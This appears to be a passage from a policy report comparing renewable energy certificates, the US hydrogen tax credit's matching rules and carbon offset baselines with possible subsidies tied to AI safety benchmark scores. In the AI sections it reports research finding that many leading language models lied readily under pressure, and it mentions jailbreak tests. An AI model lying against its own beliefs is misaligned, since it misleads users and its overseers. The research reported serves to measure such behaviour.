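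The 10% is a rough measure of what the companies achieved. Removing RECs from the accounts means assuming that buying them had no effect on anyone's emissions. If some of the purchases helped get wind farms built, 10% is too low. But part of the 10% may have come from utilities closing coal plants, which would have lowered the companies' figures without any effort from them. Even so, only very generous assumptions about how much RECs reduce emissions would bring the figure back up to 31%.

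The industry argues that steady demand for RECs encourages developers. Lesley Hunter of the American Council on Renewable Energy told Scientific American that this demand is important to how the US market functions, and that certificates bought through power purchase agreements can directly lead to new generation. *Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization* (2025) credits the market-based rules with "profound benefits" for clean energy and puts voluntary purchases at 100 gigawatts by 2025.

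Buyers have also been changing what they buy. Unbundled RECs were the largest category of voluntary purchases in 2013, but power purchase agreements had overtaken them by 2023, according to *Status and Trends in the U.S. Voluntary Power Market* (O'Shaughnessy, Jena and Salyer, 2025). In 2023, these agreements and similar contracts with utilities supplied about 46% of the market, which had grown from 64 million megawatt-hours in 2013 to 319 million.

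This is a good defence of long-term contracts but a weak one of unbundled RECs. As with the orphan drugs, we can't tell from a rising total how many plants the purchases caused. Even some of the plants behind long-term contracts might have found another buyer, now that wind and solar are cheap.

### Why stricter rules moved one number and not the other

In *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025) tried a less drastic adjustment than throwing out every certificate, using a newer sample of 206 companies. They applied three rules that reformers had proposed, which would accept a REC only if it came from a plant that was nearby and fairly new, and was bought through a power purchase agreement.

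Between their base year, typically 2019, and 2022, the companies more than doubled their REC purchases and reported a combined cut of 21%. Under all three rules, the cut would have been 17%, but the share of companies behind on their targets would have risen from 28% to 50%.

Arithmetic can explain much of the contrast, because the rules disqualify certificates in both the base year and 2022, which raises the emissions figures for both years. Suppose a company reports 100 tonnes in its base year and 79 in 2022, a cut of 21%. If disqualified certificates had hidden 20 tonnes in the base year and 20.6 tonnes in 2022, the corrected figures would be 120 and 99.6, a cut of 17%. The correction raises the company's 2022 emissions by about a quarter but reduces the cut by only four percentage points. If the hidden amount had stayed at 20 tonnes, the corrected cut would still have been smaller than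 reported, at 17.5%. The correction shrinks the cut unless hidden emissions fall by at least as large a percentage as reported emissions.

If this company had promised a 20% cut, the correction would move it from just ahead of its target to behind it. A correction of a few points can do this to many companies at once, while a few large emitters that the rules barely affect can still dominate the combined figure. Bjørn and colleagues also found a small group of companies that had been replacing doubtful RECs with valid ones. These companies would look better under the stricter rules, which offsets some of the losses elsewhere.

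The difference between the earlier 10% and the 17% doesn't show that RECs improved, because the two figures use different samples, years and adjustments. A certificate that passes the three rules may still come from a plant that would have been built anyway.

### The attempt to change the rules

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol began revising its 2015 guidance in 2022. A working group of about 45 experts spent two years on the draft, which was open for public comment from October 2025 to January 2026. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes the main proposed changes to the market-based method. Large organisations would have to match their RECs to their electricity use hour by hour instead of over a whole year, and the power would have to come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to them.

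This would stop claims like the example in NRDC's *The Once in a Generation Chance to Fix Corporate Emissions Reporting*, in which a factory in Pennsylvania claims to run at night on solar power from Texas. To limit costs, the draft exempted most organisations from hourly matching, allowed standard usage profiles where hourly data did not exist, and included a clause to protect existing contracts.

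Neither rule requires additionality. A company could satisfy both with certificates from a 50-year-old dam on its own grid, as long as the dam was running at the right hours. Bjørn, Gebara and Brander had argued in January 2025 that undeliverable power, double counting and a lack of additionality are separate faults, and that fixing one will not necessarily fix the others. For additionality, they suggested an investment test, in which an analyst models a project's finances to see whether it would have been viable without the income from certificates.

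Hourly matching might still have helped indirectly. Clean power is scarce on a winter night, so certificates for those hours would cost more and might pay for new plants or batteries. Langer and Brander reviewed modelling studies and found that most of them showed significant emission cuts only with hourly matching. However, every one of those studies also assumed that the certificates came from newly built plants, which the Protocol's draft did not require. (The designers of the US hydrogen tax credit put the two rules together.)

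Nearly 1,100 responses arrived from 56 countries. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of them, while non-profits and academics sent 13%. Support for both rules was low overall. Companies and industry groups supported hourly matching least, and non-profits and academics were split on it. Non-profits, academics, government bodies and consultants more often supported than opposed deliverability. The consultation was open, so the respondents were not a representative sample. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) reports that 466 of them were individual companies, many of which would presumably have had to follow the new rules. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that in April 2026 more than 60 companies, including Apple, Amazon and General Motors, jointly asked the Protocol to make some of the changes optional.

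Opponents made a serious argument that every extra cost shrinks the market, because voluntary buyers can stop buying. A company with offices on a dozen grids can now combine its demand and sign one large contract for a new wind farm wherever the wind is best. If it had to match each office's electricity use by hour and region, it might instead buy a few local certificates, or give up. John Powers of Schneider Electric, an energy technology company, told ESG Today that the draft would steer capital away from the most effective action available to voluntary buyers. Many respondents also considered the existing method accurate, because they thought it should record what a company buys, not which electricity it physically uses.

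Supporters of the stricter rules argued that RECs are too cheap to finance much new supply, because buyers who can use any REC from any hour can choose from a surplus that costs almost nothing. They said narrower rules would make acceptable certificates scarcer and raise their price enough to finance new supply at the times and places that lack it. Some of these respondents also wanted to accept claims only from newer projects.

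The reformers are probably right about unbundled RECs, given prices of around $2, and the companies are probably right about long-term contracts, given their growth. According to the Protocol's summary, feedback suggested that the draft's compromise might satisfy neither side, because the exemptions weakened the rules and the rules still deterred buyers. A rule that exempted good contracts and excluded cheap certificates might satisfy more people, but officials would need to define a good contract.

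In July 2026 the Protocol's standards board called for more work on several versions of the market-based method, which reflected different theories of how it should cut emissions. The board sent the open questions back to the working group and left open the possibility of another public consultation. After four years, the effort to fix the method had made the disagreement much clearer but had not produced a new rule.

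### When safety scores rise with capability

The AI counterpart of the old dam is a safety benchmark on which scores rise whenever models become more capable. Suppose a government pays a developer for each point its newest model gains on a truthfulness test. The developer trains a larger model because customers want better coding help. The larger model also stores more facts, so it gives fewer false answers and scores ten points higher on the test. The government has paid for progress the developer would have made anyway, even though the score is accurate and nobody cheated.

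Ren, Basart and colleagues examined how common such benchmarks were in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected dozens of language models' results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and reduced each model's results to a single capability score. To do this they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests that captures the most variation among models. They then checked how closely the models' ranking by capability score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

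Many of the rankings were very similar. Capability correlated strongly with scores on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt models to repeat popular misconceptions, and on ETHICS, which tests whether models can recognise common moral judgements. The correlation was much weaker for tests of social bias and of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous.

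The choice of formula could matter as much as the choice of topic. Researchers have several ways to score calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it rose with capability. A measure of calibration error alone was much less closely tied to capability. Two governments could therefore both reward calibration but use different measures, and only one of them would be paying mainly for general progress.

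Developers have long since replaced the models behind those results, and the exact correlations may have changed. *The MASK Benchmark*, a 2025 follow-up from some of the same researchers, suggests that the distinction still matters. It measures honesty separately from accuracy. The researchers first asked a model a question neutrally to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else, for instance by giving it the job of defending a company's reputation. They counted an answer as a lie only if it contradicted the model's belief. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many leading models that did well on older truthfulness tests lied readily under pressure.

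A government would have a better case for rewarding improvement on a test like MASK, because developers do not seem to get that improvement just by building larger models. Even so, a low correlation with capability does not show that the improvement depends on a subsidy, since customers may already be demanding it. Improvements that correlate highly with capability can still be valuable. A model that makes fewer factual errors may well be safer to use, just as power from an old dam is clean, but a subsidy is poorly spent on a benefit that would have come anyway.

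The government could adjust safety scores much as Bjørn and his co-authors adjusted the figures for the 115 companies. If a model gained 12 points on a safety test, and models that made a similar advance in capability typically gained 9, the government could pay for the other 3. But the 9 points would include the effect of developers' routine safety work, and the government would have to re-estimate the figure as their methods changed. An investment test would get closer to the counterfactual, because the government would have to judge whether the developer would have funded the work without the credit. An outside analyst can estimate this for a wind farm from construction costs and electricity prices, but most of the evidence about a safety project inside an AI company would have to come from the company claiming the credit.

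## Matching rules in the hydrogen tax credit

The US Treasury faced a similar problem when it had to decide which electricity counts as clean for the hydrogen tax credit. It based its rules on a power plant's age, location and hours of operation, which outsiders can check, instead of asking companies what they would have done without the money. The hydrogen credit is the closest precedent for a large tax credit tied to an AI safety score because its amount also depends on a technical measurement.

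### What the credit pays for

Oil refineries and chemical plants already use hydrogen. Most producers make it from natural gas, a process that releases about 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide for every kilogram of hydrogen. An electrolyser, a machine that splits water with an electric current, releases none on site, so the emissions from its hydrogen depend on how its electricity is generated.

Congress created the credit in 2022 as section 45V of the tax code. A producer can claim it for ten years after a plant opens. The rate depends on the emissions from making the hydrogen, in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent (a unit that also counts other greenhouse gases, according to how much warming they cause). de Marigny, Bresson and colleagues, in *Final Section 45V Clean Hydrogen Production Tax Credit Regulations*, give the rates before inflation:

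| Emissions per kilogram of hydrogen | Credit per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Below 0.45 kg | $3.00 |
| 0.45 to 1.5 kg | $1.00 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 kg | $0.75 |
| 2.5 to 4 kg | $0.60 |

Producers that do not meet federal wage and apprenticeship standards get a fifth of these amounts. The law also requires an unrelated party to verify that the producer made the hydrogen and sold or used it, according to the IRS's final regulations, *Credit for Production of Clean Hydrogen and Energy Credit* (2025).

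The credit's steps create the same kind of incentive as the Gas Guzzler Tax. A producer that cuts its emissions from 0.46 to 0.44 kilograms roughly triples its credit, but cutting them from 0.44 to zero earns nothing more, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Section 45V Clean Hydrogen Production Credit* (2026) points out.

The top rate is very hard to reach with ordinary grid power. An electrolyser uses about 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of hydrogen. If gas-fired plants supplied all of it, each kilogram of hydrogen would cause about 20 kilograms of emissions, twice as much as conventional hydrogen. A producer could therefore get only about 2% of its electricity from gas before losing the $3 rate. Even the average American power mix is too dirty for the lowest rate, so a producer on the grid needs certificates to show that it used cleaner power.

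### Running on gas and claiming solar

Suppose an electrolyser uses one megawatt-hour every hour, day and night, and makes 480 kilograms of hydrogen a day. Its owner buys certificates from a solar farm that generates three megawatt-hours an hour for eight hours around midday, or 24 megawatt-hours a day, which equals the electrolyser's daily use. Under annual matching, which compares only the yearly totals, all the hydrogen counts as solar-powered and earns $1,440 a day in tax credits at the top rate.

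For the other 16 hours, the electrolyser runs on whatever the grid supplies. If that is gas power, it causes 6.4 tonnes of emissions a day, or about 13 kilograms per kilogram of hydrogen. The solar farm's midday surplus might make up for this by replacing gas power elsewhere, but it replaces little or none if the grid already has plenty of solar power at midday, or if someone would have built the solar farm anyway.

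Ricks, Xu and Jenkins (2022), in *Minimizing emissions from grid-based hydrogen production in the United States*, use two formulas to separate what a producer can report from what happens to the grid:

Attributed emissions = Σₜ [max(0, *L*ₜ − *C*ₜ) × *a*ₜ] ÷ *H*

System-wide change = (*E*₁ − *E*₀) ÷ *H*

In the first formula, *L*ₜ is the electricity the electrolyser uses in hour *t*, *C*ₜ is the clean electricity its owner has bought for that hour, *a*ₜ is the grid's average emission rate and *H* is the amount of hydrogen. The "max" term stops a surplus in one hour from cancelling a shortfall in another. In the solar example, the formula counts no dirty power at midday and one megawatt-hour in each of the other 16 hours. Annual matching leaves out the "max" term, so surpluses can cancel shortfalls.

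In the second formula, *E*₁ is the grid's total emissions with the electrolyser, and *E*₀ is what they would have been without it. Meters can supply the figures for the first formula, but nobody can measure *E*₀ because it is hypothetical. A tax authority therefore has to pay according to the result of the first formula, although the result of the second is the one that matters for the climate.

### The western grid in 2030

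Ricks and his co-authors at Princeton estimated both numbers with a computer simulation of the western United States in 2030. It divided the region into six zones and calculated the cheapest combination of power plants to build, close and run, hour by hour, over 18 representative weeks. They added a one-gigawatt electrolyser to one zone at a time, applied different rules to it and compared the results with a grid that had no electrolyser.

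With no rule, each kilogram of hydrogen caused more than 10 kilograms of emissions in every zone, and nearly 40 in Wyoming and Colorado. The extra fossil power came from existing coal and gas plants that ran more often or stayed open longer.

Under annual matching, producers bought the cheapest local wind or solar power in bulk and ran their electrolysers nearly all year. They matched all their electricity on paper, but the real change in generation was almost the same as with no rule. Federal subsidies had already made it profitable to build far more wind and solar than state laws required. Certificates were so plentiful that hydrogen producers could pay "effectively zero" for power from plants that developers would have built anyway. Weekly matching failed in the same way.

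Ricks and colleagues suggest treating a certificate price near zero as a warning sign, since officials can observe the price but not the counterfactual. As with the $2 RECs, a price that low is unlikely to have affected anyone's decision to build.

The credit itself caused much of the increase in emissions. At $3 per kilogram, it is worth six cents for every kilowatt-hour an electrolyser uses, so producers can make a profit even when electricity is expensive and coal or gas plants are supplying the extra demand. When the researchers removed the credit and assumed that hydrogen sold for $1 per kilogram, producers ran their electrolysers only when cheap clean power was available, and emissions were very low even without a matching rule.

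Hourly matching did better than every alternative and brought the real increase in emissions close to zero in several cases. It added $0 to $1 per kilogram to the cost of hydrogen. But it could not always prevent emissions from rising. In the Wyoming and Colorado zone, hydrogen producers took some of the best wind sites, and the rest of the grid kept more coal plants open instead of building wind farms on worse sites.

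### What each test prevents

One of the three tests in the hydrogen rules, temporal matching, requires the clean power to be generated in the same period as the hydrogen is produced. If that period is an hour, a plant cannot claim midday solar power for hydrogen it makes at night.

Incrementality requires the clean power to come from a new source. Without this rule, a producer could buy the output of an old dam, and the dam's previous customers would probably get their electricity from fossil plants instead. In the simulation, hourly matching lost all its benefit when producers could use existing plants, and it also failed when they could use new plants that a state had already ordered utilities to build.

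Deliverability requires the power to come from somewhere that can supply the electrolyser. Ricks and colleagues tested this with two zones joined by a crowded transmission line. Hydrogen made with local solar power did not raise emissions in either zone. Emissions rose sharply when a producer in one zone bought its solar power from the other, because the line was sometimes full and local fossil plants had to make up the shortfall.

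Energy Innovation's *What to Know About Final 45V Tax Credit Rules for Electrolytic Hydrogen* claims that dropping any one test makes hydrogen two to five times as dirty as conventional hydrogen. The Princeton results for annual matching suggest a range from about as dirty as conventional hydrogen to four times as dirty, depending on the region.

### Why the studies disagreed

A study by the consultancy E3 came to nearly the opposite conclusion about annual matching. The study, *Analysis of Hourly & Annual GHG Emissions Accounting for Hydrogen Production* (Olson, Gangelhoff and colleagues, 2023), examined 40 combinations of power market, year, and wind and solar mix. With annual matching, emissions stayed below 0.45 kilograms in 34 of them and fell overall in 25, because the wind and solar power replaced dirtier electricity than the electrolyser used. Hourly matching made hydrogen 14% to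 108% more expensive.

The study assumed that all the clean power was additional, though, so it could not show the problem that made annual matching fail in the Princeton simulation. Both studies also had ties to parties with a financial interest. The American Council on Renewable Energy, an industry group, paid for the E3 study, although E3 kept editorial control. Gifts from Google, GE and ClearPath funded the Princeton work, and Jenkins held a stake in a geothermal company, which would benefit from an hourly rule because geothermal plants run around the clock.

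Academic researchers also disagreed. In *Temporal regulation of renewable supply for electrolytic hydrogen*, Zeyen, Riepin and Brown simulated Germany's 2025 grid with constant hydrogen demand. Annual matching raised emissions by up to 4 kilograms per kilogram of hydrogen if producers had to run non-stop, but cut them by 5 kilograms if producers could shift production to cheaper hours. With cheap hydrogen storage, hourly matching added only 7% to 8% to the cost. Without any storage, it cost 2.6 times as much as monthly matching.

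Giovanniello, Cybulsky and colleagues (2023), in *Clean electricity procurement for electrolytic hydrogen*, traced the conflict to two definitions of additionality. In the Princeton simulation, any newly built wind or solar plant counted as additional. Hydrogen producers competed with other customers for the same projects, so a wind farm that would have supplied a city could supply an electrolyser instead, and an old coal plant might stay open to serve the city. Zeyen and colleagues first worked out which plants would be built without hydrogen and fixed those in place. Hydrogen producers then had to add plants of their own and could not divert projects from other customers.

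Giovanniello and colleagues tested both definitions on the Texas and Florida grids. Annual matching caused emissions far above the tax credit's limits when hydrogen producers competed with other customers, but almost no emissions when they did not. They recommended annual matching at first, hourly matching later, and no hourly requirement once the grid is very clean.

Their explanation also shows why choosing a rule is difficult. Officials can check whether a wind farm is new, but not whether someone else would have built it anyway. If they could check that, annual matching might be good enough. Hourly matching partly makes up for their inability to verify additionality.

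The effect of annual matching on emissions also depends on the weather. Ricks et al. and Zeyen et al. each simulated a single weather year, while Giovanniello and Mallapragada (2026), in *Emissions and cost tradeoffs of time-matched clean electricity procurement*, used nine for Texas. Annual matching had little effect on emissions, or reduced them, in six of those years, but in the worst year it added 14 kilograms of emissions per kilogram of hydrogen. Emissions rose when producers relied mostly on solar power, because their solar farms displaced others that would have supplied the grid, and gas plants ran the electrolysers at night.

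Hourly matching reduced emissions in all nine years. It cost $0.68 to $1.18 more per kilogram than annual matching when the researchers designed the hydrogen project for one year's weather, and $1.29 more when they designed it for all nine years together. Projects designed for a single year left at least one hour unmatched in 48 of 90 trials with other years' weather, while the nine-year design matched every hour in all ten of its trials.

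The researchers also found that relaxing the hourly rule to require matching at least 90% of the electricity in each hour cut the cost of hydrogen by 3.4%, and relaxing it to 80% cut the cost by 6.8%. At 80%, the project still added almost nothing to emissions. Full matching had produced enough surplus clean power to reduce emissions elsewhere, and the looser rule mostly lost that reduction. The savings were small compared with the 35% that full hourly matching had added to the cost.

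### How the Treasury softened the tests

The Treasury proposed all three tests in December 2023 and received more than 30,000 comments. In the final rule of January 2025, it loosened each test but kept all three. EnergyTech's *Treasury Department, IRS Release Final Rules on IRA Tax Credit* reports that the Treasury kept them because it concluded that hydrogen plants would otherwise cause extra emissions by adding to the demand for electricity.

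The incrementality rule requires a power plant to have started operating no more than 36 months before the hydrogen plant did. An older power plant can count if its owner recently added carbon capture equipment, and new capacity from an expansion can also count. The deliverability rule normally requires the electricity to come from the same region as the hydrogen plant, but a producer can import it from another region if records show the transfer hour by hour. Hourly matching starts in 2030, two years later than in the draft, and until then producers can match over a whole year. Hydrogen plants that open before 2030 are not exempt and will have to switch to hourly matching.

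Some nuclear reactors are also exempt from the age limit. A reactor qualifies if it was at risk of closing and has either a direct connection to the hydrogen plant or a ten-year contract with it. The owner must prove the risk by showing that the reactor's revenue was below a set level in two of the years from 2017 to 2021. This test is hard to game because companies cannot change their past revenue, but a reactor that was struggling in 2018 may be profitable now. The exception makes sense in principle because a contract that keeps a reactor open adds clean power.

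The age limit also does not apply if the power plant and the hydrogen plant are both in states with a strict cap on emissions and a target of fully clean electricity by 2050. The Treasury named California and Washington. It reasoned that utilities there could not legally use more fossil power to replace the power that hydrogen producers bought. The Texas study offers some support for this. When the researchers required 60% to 80% of the grid's other electricity to come from wind and solar, annual matching did about as well as hourly matching and cost less. But the Treasury's reasoning depends on the states enforcing their limits.

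Producers must back their claims with RECs or similar certificates, which from 2030 must show the hour of generation. As de Marigny and colleagues explain, even a hydrogen producer with its own wind farm next door needs certificates, because the farm might previously have supplied the grid.

Business groups wanted more flexibility. NAM, a lobby group for manufacturers, called the rule a good start but asked for further changes. Steptoe's *Department of Treasury's Final Hydrogen Tax Credit Regulations Incorporate Significant Improvements* suggested that persuading the Trump administration to rewrite the rule might be less risky for the industry than suing.

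In its July 2025 budget law, Congress kept the credit but moved the deadline for starting construction from the beginning of 2033 to the beginning of 2028. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described the three tests as they stood in the January 2025 rule. The Treasury has since proposed changes to a separate tax credit for carbon capture, and IEEFA warns in *Planned Treasury rule change could hide billions in CO2 tax credit claims* that the changes would make companies' claims harder to verify.

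Few companies may ever use the hydrogen rules. Congress's tax forecasters had expected the credit to cost $7.2 billion from 2024 to 2028, but a year later they estimated $400 million for 2025 to 2029. The Congressional Research Service thinks the new deadline probably does not explain the drop, since companies can still start building until 2028. It attributes the drop to the difficulty of forecasting a new industry. Hourly matching is still more than three years away, so the evidence that it works comes from simulations, not operating plants.

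The European Union also requires new, local renewable power for hydrogen, with monthly matching at first and hourly matching by 2030. Australia published draft rules in June 2026 that would require producers to match their electricity with renewable generation on the same grid (Brown, 2026, *Australia Unveils Grid-Matching Rules to Power Clean Hydrogen*).

### Matching a safety certificate to the AI model in use

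An AI safety certificate would also describe something specific. An assessor tests one version of a model, on one date and in one configuration, meaning the instructions, filters, tools and settings that surround it. Developers often update a model without changing the product's name, and they sell the same version in several configurations. If the law attached a certificate to the product name, a developer could claim the benefit for systems that nobody had tested. (Developers can also submit special variants to leaderboards.)

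Suppose the government offered the 10% buyers' credit that Arbel proposed, and customers of one AI product bought a trillion tokens in a year at $10 per million. An assessor tested version 1 in January, with its safety filter on and without access to tools.

| What customers used | Tokens | Did the assessor test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, filter on, no tools | 300 billion | Yes |
| Version 1, filter off for approved businesses | 100 billion | No |
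| Version 1.1, filter on, no tools | 400 billion | No |
| Version 1.1, filter on, with web browsing and code tools | 200 billion | No |

Customers would get $1 million in credits if the certificate applied to the product name, but only $300,000 if the credit covered just the tested version and configuration. The untested 70% might be safe, but the certificate provides no evidence either way.

Matching by version would serve the same purpose as temporal matching, because it ties the test result to the version that was running when the customer used the model. Matching by configuration resembles deliverability, because a filter that was on during the test does not protect a customer who uses the model without it.

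Matching by version would require the assessor to record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Any change to the weights would change the fingerprint. Matching by configuration would also require the certificate to list the filters, tools, standing instructions and other settings. The developer would log which combination of weights and settings handled each request, and an outside assessor would check a sample of the logs against the certificates. A customer that trained the model further on its own data would create a new version, which would need its own test.

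Testing every configuration of each version could become expensive. Three filter settings, four sets of tools and five sets of instructions make 60 configurations. If the developer updated the model every month, the assessor would have to run 720 tests a year. The assessor could reduce the work by testing each version only in its riskiest configuration, with filters off and every tool on, and letting a pass cover the safer ones. But some useful products would fail because of settings that few customers use, and assessors might misjudge which configuration is riskiest.

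Any exemption from testing would have to depend on a configuration's risk and not just on how much it is used. The Texas result for partial matching does not justify testing only the configurations that account for 80% of use. A hydrogen project's surplus clean power in one hour can make up for dirty power in another, but a million harmless answers do not undo one that helps somebody build a weapon. The rarest configuration could also be the most dangerous, such as a version without filters for a few specialist customers.

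The government would also need to decide how long to accept an old test. The hydrogen rules let a producer spend the full ten years of the credit using the version of the official emissions calculator that was current when construction began, which gives investors in an expensive plant some certainty. AI developers replace their models much faster than hydrogen producers replace plants, and an old safety test may miss new dangers or leak into training data. A certificate should therefore probably expire after months instead of years.

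If strict matching meant that every change cancelled the certificate, a developer that found a dangerous flaw might put off fixing it until the next scheduled test. The government could allow a short grace period for urgent safety fixes if the developer reported each change immediately and had the new version tested soon after. Developers would then have an incentive to call ordinary updates urgent, so the assessor would need to see what had changed.

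## Inflated baselines in carbon offsets

Even if a government tested the exact AI model that customers use, it could not work out how much to pay for an improvement without knowing the starting point. Carbon offset schemes have had this problem for about twenty years. A project earns one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that it keeps out of the atmosphere. The project's owner sells the credits to companies or governments that want to compensate for their emissions.

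A false credit can do more harm than a wasted subsidy. If a power station burns more coal because it holds a credit, and the project that sold the credit has not cut emissions, total emissions rise.

### How a 20% error doubles the credits

In its simplest form, the formula is:

Credits = baseline emissions − measured emissions

The baseline is meant to equal the counterfactual, the emissions that would have occurred without the project. Most schemes also subtract leakage, the emissions a project pushes elsewhere, as when loggers move to another forest. Meters and surveys can supply the measured emissions, but nobody can observe the baseline.

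Suppose a factory would have emitted 100 tonnes, and new equipment cuts this to 80. The owner has earned 20 credits. If the owner convinces the scheme's administrator that the factory would have emitted 120 tonnes, the owner gets 40. Inflating the baseline by 20% has doubled the credits.

Small improvements measured against a large, uncertain baseline are the easiest to exaggerate. If the equipment had saved only 5 tonnes, the same 20-tonne error would have produced 25 credits, five times the number earned. If it had eliminated all 100 tonnes, the owner would have received 120 credits, only a fifth too many.

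### How many credits were real

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. The credits they assessed came to 972 million, about a fifth of all those issued to date. They estimated that less than 16% represented real reductions. (Their totals, with 812 million unsupported credits out of 972 million, give a figure slightly above 16%.)

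The results varied widely by type of project. HFC-23 and SF6 in the table are powerful greenhouse gases that chemical plants produce as waste.

| Type of project | Share of credits that were real | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power | No significant effect | One study, covering 1,494 credited projects in China |
| Improved forest management | No significant effect | Two studies of 106 American projects |
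| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Two studies of 52 projects |
| Destroying SF6 | 16% | One study of Russian plants |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Three studies of 48 projects |
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68% | Two studies of plants in China, Mexico and Russia |

For each project, Probst and colleagues divided the reductions that researchers thought it had achieved by the credits it had received. They then averaged the results within each type, giving more weight to projects with more credits:

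Share real = Σ(*s*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ) ÷ Σ*c*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is the real share for project *i* and *c*ᵢ is its number of credits. If one project has 9 million credits, of which 10% are real, and another has 1 million that are all real, the result is 19%, while a simple average of the two shares would be 55%.

The 16% is a rough figure. Probst and colleagues counted an effect as zero where a study found no statistically significant one, although a small effect can go undetected. They did this for wind power and forest management, two of the three largest sources of unsupported credits. Estimates for the same projects can also differ by method. Two research teams assessed the same 26 deforestation projects, and one put the share of real credits at 10.5% while the other put it at 18.5%. Several co-authors, including Lambert Schneider and Thales West, had also written studies used in the estimate, so they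 were partly reviewing their own work.

Other limitations suggest that the true figure is even lower. The cookstove studies, for example, did not check whether households would have bought better stoves anyway, and the estimate leaves out the risk that a protected forest later burns down.

The analysis did not cover four-fifths of all credits, some of which may be better. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, reviewed a United Nations scheme for countries with emissions targets. They judged that about three-quarters of its credits probably did not represent additional cuts. But they gave a high rating to one of the six largest project types, the removal of nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants. The size of the problem therefore depends on which types of project a scheme pays for.

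### Wind farms that did not need the money

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the largest offset scheme, let projects in developing countries sell credits to polluters in rich ones. For renewable energy, it relied on an investment test in which a developer had to show that a project's expected annual return was below a benchmark without the credits and above it with them. Bjørn, Gebara and Brander later suggested the same kind of test for renewable energy certificates.

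If the benchmark were 12%, a wind farm expected to earn 13% without credits should fail. But its developer might assume slightly weaker winds, report a return of 11% and pass. Developers supplied the figures, often without the underlying data, and officials had no reliable way to check them.

In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) identified some registered projects that would have been built anyway, without estimating anyone's profits. They used data on 1,346 Indian wind farms from 1992 to 2013, 476 of which had registered for credits. For each registered farm, they looked for an unregistered one from the same state and year that was smaller, less windy and farther from a grid connection. If a developer had found the worse site worth building on without credits, the better site must have been worth building on without them too.

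In one pair, in Gujarat in 2011, a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi received credits. Ten miles away at Surajbari, a developer finished a 7.5-megawatt wind farm without them, even though the developer expected about 5% less power per megawatt and the site was three miles farther from the nearest substation.

Calel and colleagues found such a comparison for 257 of the 476 registered farms. Those 257 received 52% of the credits, or about 27 million. This share is a minimum, because a farm with no weaker neighbour may also have been profitable without the credits.

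The method assumes that farms in the same state and year did not differ in other ways that mattered more. The researchers tested this assumption on about 200 approved projects that they could not match to any finished wind farm. Developers had probably abandoned many of these projects as unprofitable. Only 6.8% of these projects would have counted as plainly viable, compared with 54% of the registered farms that went ahead, which is good evidence for the assumption.

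The researchers also simulated giving out the credits by lottery. The CDM's selection process did worse than the lottery in 99.6% of draws, giving more credits to the plainly viable farms.

This is an extreme case of self-selection, in which the companies that join a voluntary scheme are those that gain most from it. Applying cost money, which may have put off small and marginal projects. Calel and colleagues also blame Indian officials for favouring large wind farms on good sites, and the CDM's board for lacking the resources and political freedom to reject them. The researchers chose to study Indian wind power partly because experts had expected the CDM to work well there.

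If officials could not tell which wind farms needed the money, they would probably struggle to tell which AI safety teams did.

### Forests that were already above average

A scheme can stop developers from inventing their own baselines by giving every developer in a region the same one. California's program, which does something close to this, lets companies covered by the state's emissions cap meet part of their obligations with credits, mostly from forests across the United States.

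A landowner who joins receives most of the credits at the start. The number depends on the difference between the carbon in the forest now and the average amount that the owner predicts it would hold over the next 100 years without the scheme. To stop owners from claiming that they would have cut down every tree, the state requires the predicted average to be at least the regional average for similar forests, which the rules call "common practice".

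Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic over‐crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, found that 89% of the projects they examined had a baseline within 5% of the lowest allowed, which was the regional average. Projects bunched near this limit, as cars do just above a fuel-economy cut-off. The number of credits therefore depended on the regional average and hardly at all on the owners' predictions.

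Those averages combined very different forests. In the Southern Cascades, the region with the most projects, the state averaged wet forests near the coast together with drier ones inland. The floor for mixed conifers was 121.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre, but the average in the wettest zone was 150.5. Projects clustered in that zone, where the owner of an average forest could claim nearly 29 tonnes an acre before deductions without growing any extra trees.

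Badgley and colleagues recalculated the floor for 65 projects, using US Forest Service plots with a similar mix of tree species. They found that 30 million of the 102 million credits the state had issued, or 29%, were excess. Those excess credits were worth about $410 million. Allowing for sampling error, the excess was probably between 20% and 38%. One project in New Mexico had enrolled under a category whose official average was zero. It received 4.4 million credits, and by the researchers' calculation it should have received none.

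Some forests received too few credits. If landowners had joined at random, the shortfalls and excesses might have roughly cancelled out, but owners who stood to gain from an error had more reason to join.

The regulator had maintained that combining neighbouring zones changed the averages by no more than 10%, but in the wettest part of the Southern Cascades the change was 19%. An Environmental Defense Fund study later found that the programme had overestimated carbon storage in one ecologically diverse region. The group presented the result as an opportunity to improve the market, while others want to close the market. Barbara Haya, a Berkeley researcher and one of Badgley's co-authors, said many approved projects did little to fight climate change, according to E&E News' *California should end its emissions offset program, researchers say*.

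The 29% excess is compatible with the finding by Probst and colleagues that improved forest management had no significant effect, because the two results rest on different comparisons. Badgley and colleagues corrected the regional average but accepted the owners' claim that they would otherwise have logged down to it. The studies behind the finding of no significant effect compared enrolled forests with similar land outside the scheme and found no clear change in logging. In one of them, the enrolled land had already had lower harvest rates for decades. A more accurate average would have removed some of the false credits, but not those for owners who had never planned to cut the trees.

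### Making waste in order to destroy it

The wind farm and forest owners were paid for what they might have done anyway. Some chemical plants made the problem worse so that they could be paid to fix it, as cobra breeders did in colonial India.

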